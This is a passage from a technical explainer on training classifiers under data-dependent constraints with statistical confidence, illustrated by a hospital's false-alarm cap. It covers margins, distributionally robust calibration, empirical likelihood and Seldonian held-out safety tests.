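This is a uniform margin. For a choice among $N$ models, dividing the 5% risk equally among them gives $\epsilon_n = \sqrt{(\ln N + \ln 20)/(2n)}$. A model with 20 yes-or-no settings has about a million versions, so the margin is 5.8 points and the measured rate must be at most 4.2%. With 68 such settings, the margin exceeds 10 points, and the hospital would have to reject even a model with no measured false alarms.

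Sharper bounds exist for large families of models, but Xue and colleagues point out that they typically depend on features of the problem that the user doesn't know. A uniform margin is also the same size for every model, including those whose constraint value varies little from sample to sample.

### A margin measured in standard errors

A less wasteful margin depends on the model:

$$G_n(\theta) \le -z_\alpha\, s(\theta), \qquad s(\theta) = \hat\sigma(\theta)/\sqrt{n}.$$

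Here $s(\theta)$ is the standard error of the training average $G_n(\theta)$, $\hat\sigma(\theta)$ is the standard deviation of $g$ across the records, and $z_\alpha$ is the normal quantile, 1.645 for 95% confidence. For the hospital, the measured rate plus 1.645 standard errors must be at most 10%. The highest measured rate that meets this limit is about 9.05%, or 226 flagged patients.

The normal margin is smaller than Hoeffding's 188 patients, so it reduces accuracy less. At the earlier rate of 25 extra errors per 10,000 patients for each point of tightening, the normal margin adds about 24 errors and Hoeffding's about 61. The second figure is probably too low, since each point of tightening tends to add more errors as the limit gets stricter.

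In large samples, this margin also works for a model chosen by training, without the extra allowance for $N$ models. This is because, as in the one-half result, a trained model with a fixed number of parameters ends up close to $\theta^\star$, so only the sampling error near $\theta^\star$ matters. The margin moves the centre of the normal distribution 1.645 standard errors below the limit, which leaves 5% of the distribution above the limit.

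However, the tightened constraint is hard to optimise because it usually isn't convex in $\theta$, even if $g$ is. Suppose there are 100 records and a single parameter $\theta$. For 99 records, $g$ is always 0, and for the last one, $g = \theta^2 - 1$. At $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, every record has $g = 0$, so both models satisfy the tightened constraint exactly. At $\theta = 0$, $g$ falls to −1 for the last record and stays at 0 for the rest. The average falls by 0.010, but the margin grows by 0.016 because the records now differ more, so the model fails the constraint. The acceptable models are therefore separated by unacceptable ones that are at least as good on every record.

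This objection matters less for neural networks, because their constraints aren't convex to begin with. But the margin causes another problem when they learn from small random batches of records, as large models usually do. Training on batches works because the gradient of an average over a batch is correct on average. A standard error isn't an average over single records, so its gradient on a small batch is biased. Xue and colleagues avoid these problems with a robust constraint that has nearly the same value in large samples.

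The standard-error margin also doesn't account for overfitting. If memorisation lowers the hospital's measured rate by one point, a model trained to 9.05% has a true rate of around 10.05%, and the hospital again has roughly even odds of meeting its requirement.

### Enforcing the constraint on separate data

Overfitting can instead be repaired by checking the constraint on records the model can't memorise. According to Cotter and colleagues, Woodworth and co-authors did this in 2017 for equalized odds, a fairness requirement that compares false alarms and recall between groups. They trained a model on one part of the data, then used the other part to learn a simple correction that made both measures similar across groups. The correction has only a few adjustable numbers, so it can't overfit much. But the approach works only if a simple correction can satisfy the requirement without losing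 much accuracy.

The two-dataset method, which Cotter and colleagues presented in 2019, extends this idea to data-dependent constraints in general. It splits the records in half, using the first half to update the model's parameters $\theta$ with the loss and the surrogate constraint, and the second half to update the multipliers $\lambda$ with the true count. If the model has memorised healthy patients in the first half, it will still flag too many in the second, so $\lambda$ rises until the rate in that half falls.

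The second half can influence the model only through the multipliers, of which there is one per constraint, while a network may have millions of parameters. Cotter and colleagues use this to prove a bound on the gap between the rate in the second half and the true rate that doesn't depend on the size of the model. With probability $1-\alpha$, the gap for $m$ constraints is less than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(10\tilde B/\eta) + \ln(2m/\alpha)}{2 n_2}},$$

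where $n_2$ is the number of records in the second half, $B$ is the range of the constraint function, $\tilde B$ limits the size of the losses, and $\eta$ is the accuracy of the optimisation. For the hospital, with 1,250 healthy patients in the second half, one constraint, $B = \tilde B = 1$ and $\eta$ = 0.01, the bound is 6.5 points at 95% confidence. That is too loose to be useful as a margin against a 10% cap, although it stays the same for ten parameters or ten million.

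The proofs assume either a solver that always finds a nearly optimal model or losses that are strongly convex, so they don't cover ordinary neural networks. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simpler algorithms with no guarantee. They compared the split with a baseline that used all the training records for both updates. The table gives test results for one of the two algorithms they tried, averaged over 100 runs. A negative violation means the average result was within the limit.

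| Task | Error, all data for both | Error, split data | Worst violation, all data for both | Worst violation, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict high-crime communities | 17.3% | 19.9% | 2.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Match business listings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 7.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Predict high incomes (Adult) | 15.6% | 16.9% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Predict reoffending (COMPAS) | 35.3% | 37.8% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

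On three of the four tasks, splitting the data reduced the violation but increased the error rate, because the parameters were trained on only half the records. On the business-listing task, which had 19 constraints, the split made almost no difference. The model already violated the worst constraint by 4.0 points on the half of the data used to enforce it, so overfitting wasn't the only problem.

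In simulations designed to encourage overfitting, Cotter and colleagues found that splitting the data helped more as the neural network grew from 5 hidden units to 100.

Splitting the data doesn't let the user choose the confidence level. The multiplier holds the model at the limit on the second half of the data, so the true rate can again fall on either side of the limit. At best, splitting brings the chance of meeting the limit back up to about 50%, after overfitting had pushed it lower. The violations can also be larger than those of a simple model trained on all the records, because the standard error for 1,250 healthy patients is 0.85 points instead of 0.6.

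This explains why the method helped so little when Xue and colleagues tried it on the Adult data. Their logistic regression had little capacity to overfit, so the split had little to correct. The method met the true constraint only marginally more often than sample-average training did, and its error rate varied more from run to run.

A hospital with a flexible model could combine the two repairs by splitting its data and adding a standard-error margin on the second half, which would make the target there about 8.7%. Training would still have tuned the multiplier to those records, so the result would be less trustworthy than a test on data not used in training.

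### What constrained learning theory guarantees

Chamon and Ribeiro proposed a general theory of learning under constraints, modelled on the "probably approximately correct" framework for ordinary learning. In the version that Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, use, a problem is learnable if, for any tolerance $\tau > 0$ and any confidence level, enough data ensure that

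$$\mathbb{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(\hat\theta_n; Z)] \le f^\star + \tau \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\hat\theta_n; Z)] \le \tau\Big\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $f^\star$ is the lowest loss that any model can achieve while satisfying the true constraint. The model has to be nearly as accurate as possible and to come close to meeting the requirement. With a tolerance of one point, the hospital would be 95% confident that its model flags at most 11% of healthy patients.

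This near-feasibility is weaker than meeting the cap. Of the thousand hospitals that trained simple models without a margin, about 950 have a true rate below 11%, so their procedure satisfies the constraint part of the guarantee even though half the hospitals exceed 10%. To meet the 10% cap itself, a hospital can train against a 9% cap with a tolerance of one point, but it needs to know that its sample is large enough for that tolerance.

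For a choice among $N$ models, the uniform margin gives a sufficient number of healthy patients for the constraint:

$$n = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2\tau^2}.$$

A tolerance of one point at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 healthy patients for a single fixed model and about 84,000 for a million models. Halving the tolerance quadruples these numbers. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about 8,000 patients in either case, because the required number grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. In the two-dataset method, the number of constraints replaces the number of models in this calculation, so a larger model doesn't require a larger second half of the data.

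Earlier guarantees for non-convex problems left an error that no amount of data could remove. Rahimi and colleagues attribute this error to using a fixed class of models, which must be rich enough for the multiplier method to recover the solution of a non-convex problem but simple enough for sample averages to be reliable. They instead let the class grow with the data, slowly enough that sampling error still shrinks. Their models are functions built from kernels, which measure the similarity between inputs. Under an additional assumption about how smoothly such functions approximate the solution, the number of records needed for near-optimal loss grows polynomially in $1/\tau$.

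Getting a single model to satisfy the constraint is harder. The two models in the earlier mixture, which flag 8% and 14% of healthy patients, can have the same penalised loss at the final value of $\lambda$, so an algorithm that returns only one of them may return the 14% model. Rahimi and colleagues define a "closure-realization gap" that measures how far this problem can move the returned model's constraint values from those of true solutions. When the gap is zero, enough data can bring the violation within any tolerance. Otherwise, some violation may remain however many records the hospital collects. They also have to assume that models trained on samples approach solutions of the population problem.

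The hospital can't use the theorem to work out how many records to collect, because the required number depends on the unknown population. It depends partly on how far below the cap a model can go. If every model flags at least 9.9% of healthy patients, the hospital needs much more data than if some models flag 2%. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that for model classes as rich as theirs, no single sample size is enough for every population, even without constraints.

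## Calibrating the constraint during training

A margin of 1.645 standard errors gives the hospital 95% confidence in large samples, but it is hard to train with, because a standard error usually isn't convex and isn't an average over single records. Xue and colleagues get almost the same margin by training the model to meet the cap on the hospital's records and on every slightly reweighted version of them. In a reweighted version, some patients count as a little more than one person and others as a little less. The amount of reweighting allowed sets the confidence level.

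### Reweighting the patients on file

In an ordinary average, each of the $n$ records has weight $1/n$. A reweighting gives record $i$ a weight $p_i$ instead, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new weights are from equal ones:

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (n p_i - 1)^2.$$

All reweightings with $D(p) \le \rho/n$ together form a divergence ball, and $\rho$ controls its size. The condition is the same as $\sum_i (np_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$, so the squared changes have a fixed total budget, and with more records each weight can change less. The training problem becomes

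$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(\theta; Z_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p:\, D(p)\le \rho/n}\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\, g(\theta; Z_i) \le 0.$$

The condition on the right is the calibrated constraint. For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, $\sqrt\rho$ should equal the normal quantile $z_\alpha$, which doesn't depend on the model or the data. At 95%, $\sqrt\rho$ is 1.645 and $\rho$ is 2.706.

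Suppose a model flags 225 of the 2,500 healthy patients on file, or 9%. Under the least favourable reweighting in the ball, each flagged patient counts as 1.105 people and each unflagged patient as 0.990. The 225 flagged patients together count as 248.5 people, which is 9.94% of 2,500, so the model passes. If it flagged 227 patients, the worst case would be 10.03% and the model would fail.

### Why the worst reweighting adds 1.645 standard errors

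Write $g_i$ for $g(\theta; Z_i)$, $\bar g$ for the ordinary average of the $g_i$, and $w_i = np_i - 1$ for the change in record $i$'s weight. The changes add up to zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i g_i = \bar g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(g_i - \bar g).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the root-mean-square of the $w_i$ times the root-mean-square of the $g_i - \bar g$. The first of these is at most $\sqrt{\rho/n}$, and the second is the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. The worst case is therefore

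$$\bar g + \sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

and the ball contains a reweighting that reaches it, in which each weight changes in proportion to how far $g_i$ lies above or below the average. Since $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error, the worst reweighting adds $\sqrt\rho$ standard errors.

This formula holds only if none of the resulting weights is negative. The hospital's smallest weight is 0.990 times the usual one, well above zero. In small or lopsided samples the condition can fail, and the worst case is then lower than the formula gives. In the earlier example with 100 records, $g$ is 0 for 99 records and $\theta^2 - 1$ for the last, so at $\theta = 0$ the formula would require a negative weight on the last record. The lowest weight allowed is zero, which makes the worst case exactly 0, so the model passes. Every other $\theta$ between −1 and 1 passes too, whereas only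 the two endpoints passed under the standard-error margin.

More generally, the calibrated constraint is convex in $\theta$ whenever $g$ is, because a weighted average of convex functions is convex if no weight is negative, and so is the largest of many such averages.

It is easy to set $\rho$ wrongly. Xue and colleagues write $\rho = z_\alpha$ when describing their simulations, but their theorem has $\sqrt\rho = z_\alpha$, and the values they list fit the theorem. A developer who set $\rho$ to 1.645 would get about 90% confidence instead of 95%. Someone used to two-sided intervals might instead set $\rho$ to 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its square root is 1.96, so the confidence would be 97.5%, and the model would be somewhat less accurate than necessary.

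### Turning the worst case into an average

The formula for the worst case still contains a standard error, so small batches of records would still give biased gradients. Xue and colleagues avoid this with a dual form, which replaces the search over $n$ weights with a search over two numbers, $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0,\ \nu}\ \left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mu\,\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{g_i-\nu}{\mu}\right) + \mu\,\frac{\rho}{n} + \nu\right\}, \qquad \varphi^*(s) = \frac{s^2}{4} + s.$$

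Here $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier for the size of the ball, and $\nu$ is one for the rule that the weights add up to one. The function $\varphi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $(t-1)^2$, the squared change that defines the divergence. Substituting it and cancelling terms leaves

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0,\ \nu}\ \left\{\bar g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(g_i-\nu)^2}{4\mu} + \mu\,\frac{\rho}{n}\right\}.$$

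The best $\nu$ is $\bar g$, which turns the middle term into $\hat\sigma^2/(4\mu)$. The best $\mu$ is $\hat\sigma\sqrt n/(2\sqrt\rho)$, which makes the last two terms equal, and their sum is $\sqrt\rho\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ as before. For the model that flags 9%, $\nu$ is −0.01, $\mu$ is 4.35, and each of the last two terms is 0.47 percentage points.

For given $\mu$ and $\nu$, the constraint is now the average over records of $g_i + (g_i-\nu)^2/(4\mu) + \mu\rho/n$, so a random batch of records gives a gradient that is correct on average.

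The quadratic form of $\varphi^*$ is valid only while all the weights are positive. Below $s = -2$, a record's weight is zero and $\varphi^*$ should stay constant at −1. Without this constant part, the expression is the standard-error margin again and can lose its convexity.

### The algorithm step by step

The training procedure extends the multiplier method described earlier.

1. Choose $\rho$ from the confidence level and a starting multiplier $\lambda_0 \ge 0$.
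2. Hold the multiplier at its current value $\lambda_t$. Find the $\theta$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ that minimise the average loss plus $\lambda_t$ times the dual expression. This is ordinary training with two extra parameters.
3. Evaluate the dual expression at these values, which gives the worst-case violation. Multiply it by a step size $\eta_t$ and add the result to $\lambda_t$. If the new multiplier is negative, set it to zero.
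4. Go back to step 2 until the values stop changing.

Suppose the step size is 5 and the current model flags 9.5% of healthy patients. Sample-average training would lower $\lambda$ by 0.025 because this rate is half a point below the 10% limit. The calibrated version uses the worst case, 10.46%, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.023 and the next model flags fewer patients. If that model flags 9%, the worst case is 9.94% and $\lambda$ falls by 0.003. The flagged share settles at about 9.05%.

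When $\lambda_t$ is zero, the dual expression drops out of step 2, so that step doesn't determine $\mu$ and $\nu$. The developer can then calculate them from the formulas above.

For a yes-or-no requirement such as the cap, Xue and colleagues use a smooth surrogate for $g$ in step 2 and the true count in step 3, so the $\mu$ and $\nu$ from step 2 are chosen for the surrogate, not the count. This mismatch makes training too strict rather than too lax, because the worst case is a minimum over $\mu$ and $\nu$, and any other values give a number at least as high.

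### Why the confidence level comes out right

The argument resembles the one for the coin flip at the limit, but with the centre of the distribution moved. Near $\theta^\star$, the worst case equals the measured average plus $\sqrt\rho$ standard errors. Training stops when this sum reaches zero, so the measured average ends up $\sqrt\rho$ standard errors below the limit. The true value differs from the measured one by the sampling error, which gives

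$$\sqrt n\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g(\hat\theta_n; Z)] \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\big(-\sqrt\rho\,\sigma,\ \sigma^2\big), \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{P_0}[g(\theta^\star; Z)].$$

The probability of meeting the requirement approaches $\mathbb{P}\{\sigma U \le \sqrt\rho\,\sigma\} = \mathbb{P}\{U \le \sqrt\rho\} = 1-\alpha$, where $U$ is a standard normal variable. The unknown $\sigma$ cancels because it appears in both the margin and the sampling error. Statisticians call such a method pivotal.

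The full proof also has to account for the loss, since sampling error in the loss affects which model the hospital gets. Xue and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of $\hat\theta_n$, which depends on the loss, and convert it into a distribution for the constraint value. The terms that involve the loss cancel in the conversion. Roughly speaking, errors in the loss move the model along the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable models, where the false-alarm rate is constant.

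If a thousand hospitals each trained a model this way, the models' true false-alarm rates would centre on 9.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. About 50 models would have rates above 10%, including about 7 above 10.5%.

### Which assumptions a neural network breaks

The theorem requires $f$ and $g$ to be twice differentiable in $\theta$. The hospital's cap breaks this condition, because a flag is a yes-or-no event. The consequences are probably mild, since the flag rate in a large population usually changes smoothly with $\theta$ even though each patient's flag doesn't.

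The population problem must also have a single best $\theta$, and the Lagrangian must curve upwards in every direction there (its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, must be positive definite). Neural networks violate both conditions. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the model's output. In networks with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. The best solutions therefore form a continuous family, and the Lagrangian is flat along it.

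These symmetries may be harmless, because every member of the family flags the same patients. A more serious problem is that a network can have several quite different solutions with nearly the same loss, and training may not find the best one. The theorem assumes that $\hat\theta_n$ solves the training problem and approaches $\theta^\star$ as the data grow, but a large network that memorises its records doesn't reliably do either. In the COMPAS experiment described earlier, the gap between training and test data was 4.3 points, more than four times the hospital's margin. Xue and colleagues used logistic regression in their main experiment, so the results don't show how far the confidence level would drop for a deep network.

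Strict complementarity, the condition that $\lambda^\star > 0$, means that the hospital must give up some accuracy to meet the cap. If this condition fails, the guarantee becomes "at least 95%" instead of "exactly 95%", because the measured rate is then at or below the tightened limit.

The result also requires a large $n$, and rarer events require a larger one. With 2,500 healthy patients and a 10% cap, the approximation is good, since a fixed model whose true rate is exactly 10% would pass the calibrated constraint in about 6% of samples, close to the intended 5%. The approximation is poor if the hospital wants serious complications in at most 1% of patients and has only 100 records. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of showing no complications among 100 patients. Its measured standard deviation is then zero, and reweighting the data can't add a complication, so the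 worst-case rate is 0%. The model therefore passes 37% of the time.

### Several requirements at once

With several requirements, each gets its own radius $\rho_k$. If $K$ of them bind, Xue and colleagues show that the probability of meeting them all approaches

$$\mathbb{P}\{U_1 \le \sqrt{\rho_1},\ \dots,\ U_K \le \sqrt{\rho_K}\},$$

where the $U_k$ are standard normal variables with the same correlations as the constraint functions $g_k$ have across patients. The table gives the arithmetic for uncorrelated requirements. Its last column applies to the hospital's cap on false alarms.

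| Binding requirements | Chance that all hold if each is set to 95% | Standard errors each needs for 95% overall | Most flags allowed among 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.64 | 226 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.95 | 222 |
| 5 | 77% | 2.32 | 217 |
| 10 | 60% | 2.57 | 214 |

Treating each requirement as if it were the only one doesn't work, but correcting for this lowers the limit by only 12 patients when the number of requirements goes from one to ten.

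Requirements are more likely to all hold if they are positively correlated. If two requirements have a correlation of 0.5 and the hospital sets each to 95%, both hold about 91% of the time, compared with 90% if they are uncorrelated. With perfect correlation, they would hold or fail together, so both would hold 95% of the time. Estimating the correlations from the data is simple, but the method is then no longer pivotal. The user can instead divide $\alpha$ equally among the requirements, which is safe under any correlation. For ten requirements, this means 2.58 standard errors each, compared with 2.57 for the exact calculation when they are uncorrelated. Estimating the correlations is therefore worthwhile only if they are strong.

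Usually only some of the requirements bind, and the hospital doesn't know in advance which ones. Setting the radii as if all of them did would be too cautious. Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure. The first stage uses sample-average training to find which constraints bind. The second stage trains again with those constraints calibrated and the rest unchanged. In large samples, the constraints that bind in training are almost certainly the ones that actually bind, so the guarantee still holds.

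In a finite sample, tightening one constraint in the second stage can leave another with no margin. Suppose the first model finds 80.5% of the sick patients on file, slightly above the required 80%. The second stage tightens the cap on false alarms, which tends to lower recall too. If recall on file drops to exactly 80%, the hospital has only about an even chance of meeting the recall requirement. A careful developer would add a margin to every constraint within a standard error or two of its limit.

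### Results on simulated orders and real data

To check the theory, Xue and colleagues simulated a newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to choose stock levels before knowing the demand. Each of the four items cost 1, sold for 2 and had normally distributed demand with a mean of 10 units. The items were split into two groups, each with a constraint on how far demand could exceed stock on average. The seller learned from 30, 300 or 3,000 past observations. The nominal confidence level for each constraint ranged from 60% to 99.5%, with 1,000 repetitions. As the samples grew, the share of runs that met each constraint approached the nominal level, and the share that met both approached its square, as expected for uncorrelated constraints. When the demands had a correlation of 0.6, more runs met both constraints.

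They also simulated a single item whose demand followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, using samples of 300, 3,000 and 30,000 observations. The average shortfall had to be at most 1 unit. This problem can be solved by hand, and the most profitable stock is about 7 units without the constraint and about 23 with it. Demand exceeds 23 units only a tenth of the time, so only about 30 of 300 observations carry information about the shortfall. Again, the results approached the theory as the samples grew. Both simulations contain functions with kinks, which the theorem's smoothness condition excludes, so the condition seems to be stronger than necessary.

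In the Adult experiment described earlier, Xue and colleagues capped the gap between men's and women's predicted rates at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 percentage points. Each of the 100 training sets was half the size of the full data set. The share of runs that met the true constraint matched the nominal confidence level at 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. Going from sample-average training to 95% confidence raised the error rate by about 2%.

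But 100 runs are too few to detect small errors in calibration. If the true probability is 95%, the observed share has a standard error of 2.2 points, so 93% and 97% would both be consistent with it. The results varied more when the constraint compared false-alarm rates, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the uneven sizes of the relevant groups. On a second data set, for predicting credit card defaults, the method again reached its nominal levels with a slightly higher error rate.

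### The statistics behind the ball

Distributionally robust optimisation means optimising against the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the idea is commonly credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They credit Ben-Tal and co-authors, and Wang, Glynn and Ye, with introducing sets that contain every distribution close to the observed data.

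Such a set is usually made large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability. If it does, the worst case in the set is at least as bad as the truth. But this makes the set much larger than necessary. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) tested the approach on a newsvendor's expected loss, with 30 observations of a demand that could take $k$ values. The standard radius depends on the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true loss 99.6% of the time for $k$ = 5 and every time for $k$ = 10 or more. With ten possible values, the margin is roughly 4.1 standard errors, when 1.96 would be enough for a two-sided interval. With one degree of freedom instead, the intervals contained the true loss 94% to 95% of the time.

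One degree of freedom is enough because the seller needs to know only the expected loss, not the whole distribution of demand. The smaller ball works because the range of averages it produces is a valid confidence interval, even though the ball may have no chance of containing the true distribution. In the hospital example, every reweighting covers only the patients on file, whereas the true population includes many others.

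This fact comes from empirical likelihood, a method that Art Owen introduced in 1988. For a candidate value $m$ of the population average, one looks for the reweighting that has this average and makes the observed data as likely as possible:

$$R(m) = \max\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^n n p_i \;:\; \sum_{i=1}^n p_i g_i = m,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i = 1,\ \ p_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

If $m$ equals the measured average, equal weights are best and $R(m)$ is 1. $R(m)$ shrinks as $m$ moves away from the measured average. Owen proved that when $m$ is the true average, $-2\log R(m)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, for any data distribution with finite, nonzero variance. The plausible values of $m$ are those for which $-2\log R(m)$ is below a chi-squared quantile, and finding them doesn't require estimating a variance.

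For the model that flags 225 of 2,500 healthy patients, $-2\log R$ at a rate of 10% is 2.86. This is above 2.706, so the hospital can rule out a true rate of 10% or more at the 95% level. The highest rate it can't rule out is 9.97%, almost the same as the 9.94% from the chi-squared ball.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extended Owen's result to a broad family of divergences, including the chi-squared divergence. They showed that, in large samples, the worst case under each divergence equals the average plus $\sqrt\rho$ standard errors, and used this to bound the lowest expected loss any decision can achieve. For a one-sided bound with 95% confidence, their radius is the 90% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, or 2.706. Xue and colleagues use the same radius for a constraint.

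The radius must be much larger to cover more than one number. Lam and Zhou (2016), in *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation*, construct intervals for the lowest achievable loss in problems with expected-value constraints. They use $p + m + 1$ degrees of freedom, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $m$ the number of constraints. With 20 parameters and one constraint, the radius corresponds to 5.8 standard errors. They acknowledge that this may be more than necessary, and their numerical evidence comes from problems with few parameters.

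### A guarantee for every model at once

The calibrated constraint gives 95% confidence only in the model that training returns. Lam aims for a stronger guarantee, that with 95% confidence the worst case is at least as high as the true value *for every model at the same time*. The hospital could then change its loss function, or pick any passing model by hand, and still have 95% confidence in its choice.

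This requires a larger ball because the hospital's sample may by chance make some models look better than they are, even if it doesn't for most. At each $\theta$, the squared sampling error in standard-error units follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The radius must cover the largest of these squared errors over all $\theta$. The margin is then $\sqrt{q_n}$ standard errors, where $q_n$ is the 95% quantile of that maximum.

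How much larger $q_n$ gets depends on how different the models are. If two models flag nearly the same patients, their sampling errors are nearly the same too, so covering both costs little more than covering one. For models with a single parameter, Lam gives an approximation that can be written as

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{largest squared error} \ge u\} \;\approx\; \mathbb{P}\{\chi^2_1 \ge u\} + \frac{L}{\pi}\,e^{-u/2},$$

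where $L$ measures how much the sampling errors change from one end of the parameter's range to the other. If $L$ is zero, all the errors move together and the margin is the usual 1.96 standard errors for a two-sided bound. If the errors at the two ends are uncorrelated, $L$ is at least $\pi/2$, which raises the margin to about 2.35.

Lam simulated upper bounds on a newsvendor's expected loss at 20 order quantities, using samples of 20 to 80 observations. Without this adjustment, the margin is about 1.96 standard errors, which should give a valid bound for any one quantity 97.5% of the time. When demand had only five possible values, the bounds held for all 20 quantities at once in only 89% to 91% of runs. The larger radius raised this to 95% or 96%.

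A hospital that commits to its loss function and training procedure in advance doesn't need Lam's stronger guarantee. But many developers train dozens of models with different settings and choose the one they like best, and the theorem for a single trained model doesn't cover that choice. Lam's guarantee would cover it if the set of possible constraint functions is simple enough for the central limit theorem to hold across all of them at once, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

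### Ratios and other non-linear requirements

The dual form works only if the constraint is an average over records. A gap between two groups' rates is not, so Xue and colleagues use the approximation described earlier, which treats the groups' shares on file as exact. In the example with two equal groups, each flagged at a 50% rate, the approximation overstated the standard error by 41%. A margin of 1.645 overstated standard errors equals about 2.33 true ones, so a hospital that asked for 95% confidence would get about 99% and a less accurate model.

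The error shrinks when flags are rarer. If 20% of each group were flagged, the actual confidence would be about 97%. This may be why the problem didn't show up on the Adult data, where most people don't have high incomes and 100 runs can't reliably distinguish 97% from 95%.

Xue and colleagues leave truly non-linear constraints, such as ratios, to future work. Part of the theory already exists. Duchi and colleagues prove their results for any sufficiently smooth function of the distribution, which includes a ratio of averages whose denominator isn't zero. A form of the constraint that works with small-batch training is still missing.

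A finished model doesn't have this problem, since it is no longer being optimised. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies Owen's method to the gap between a group's performance and a reference value. For each possible size of the gap, the method finds the most likely reweighting of the data that produces it. The gaps for which $-2\log R$ is below a cutoff form a confidence region. An auditor can use this region to test whether a model's gap differs from a stated value, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

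## Testing the finished model before release

The calibrated constraint gives 95% confidence only if training behaves as the theorem behind it assumes, which may not hold for a large neural network. The hospital can avoid those assumptions by setting aside data from some patients, training on the rest by any method, and releasing the model only if it passes a statistical test on the data set aside. This leaves less data for training, and sometimes no model passes.

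### Split, train, test

Thomas and colleagues call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who uses statistics to predict the course of history. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) gives the fullest account. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Split the records at random into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
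2. Use $D_1$ to choose one model, the candidate $\theta_c$. It should have a low loss and also look likely to pass the test in step 4.
3. Use $D_2$ to compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the candidate's constraint value. For any fixed model, $U$ must be at least as high as the true value with probability $1-\alpha$.
4. If $U \le 0$, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

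Steps 3 and 4 make up the safety test. Suppose the hospital puts 1,250 of its 2,500 healthy patients in each part, and the candidate flags 100 of the 1,250 in $D_2$, or 8.0%. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of 9.3%, which is under the cap, so the procedure returns the model. If the candidate flags 115 patients, the measured rate of 9.2% is still under the cap, but the upper bound of 10.5% is over it, so the procedure returns No Solution Found.

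### Why the guarantee holds for any kind of model

Write $G(\theta)$ for the true value of the constraint, as before. The procedure fails if it returns a candidate with $G(\theta_c) > 0$. It returns a candidate only when $U \le 0$, so every failure is a case in which the upper bound lies below the true value. The candidate depends only on $D_1$, and $D_2$ is independent of $D_1$, so as far as the test is concerned the candidate is a fixed model. Therefore

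$$\mathbb{P}\{\theta_c \text{ returned and } G(\theta_c) > 0 \mid D_1\} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\{U(\theta_c; D_2) < G(\theta_c) \mid D_1\} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

This holds for every possible $D_1$, so it also holds on average over them.

The proof doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, whether the loss is convex or whether training found a good solution. A network that memorises $D_1$ will probably fail the test on $D_2$, so overfitting leads to refusals instead of violations. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ have to be independent. If some patients have records in both, memorising those patients can help the model pass.

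The same argument covers several requirements at once. If a candidate breaks one of ten requirements, it can be released only if it passes the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time. The hospital can run all ten tests at the 95% level and still have at most a 5% chance of releasing a model that breaks any requirement. The calibrated constraint, by contrast, needed a margin of 2.57 standard errors for each of ten uncorrelated requirements, up from 1.645 for a single requirement. However, a model that meets all ten requirements is more likely to be rejected than if it had to pass only one test.

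### Four ways to compute the bound

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a flag, the hospital can choose among several bounds. The table shows how many flags each bound allows among the 1,250 held-out patients at 95% confidence and how often a model with a true rate just over 10% would pass.

| Bound | Most flags allowed | Chance that a model just over the cap passes | Valid at any sample size? |
|---|---|---|---|
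| Hoeffding | 81 (6.5%) | Under 0.01% | Yes |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 102 (8.2%) | 1.5% | Yes |
| Exact binomial | 107 (8.6%) | 4.7% | Yes |
| Normal or Student's t | 108 (8.6%) | 5.8% | No |

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with Bentkus's inequality, which shows that yes-or-no outcomes are the worst case up to a constant factor. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the combined bound works for any bounded quantity, such as a harm score between 0 and 1.

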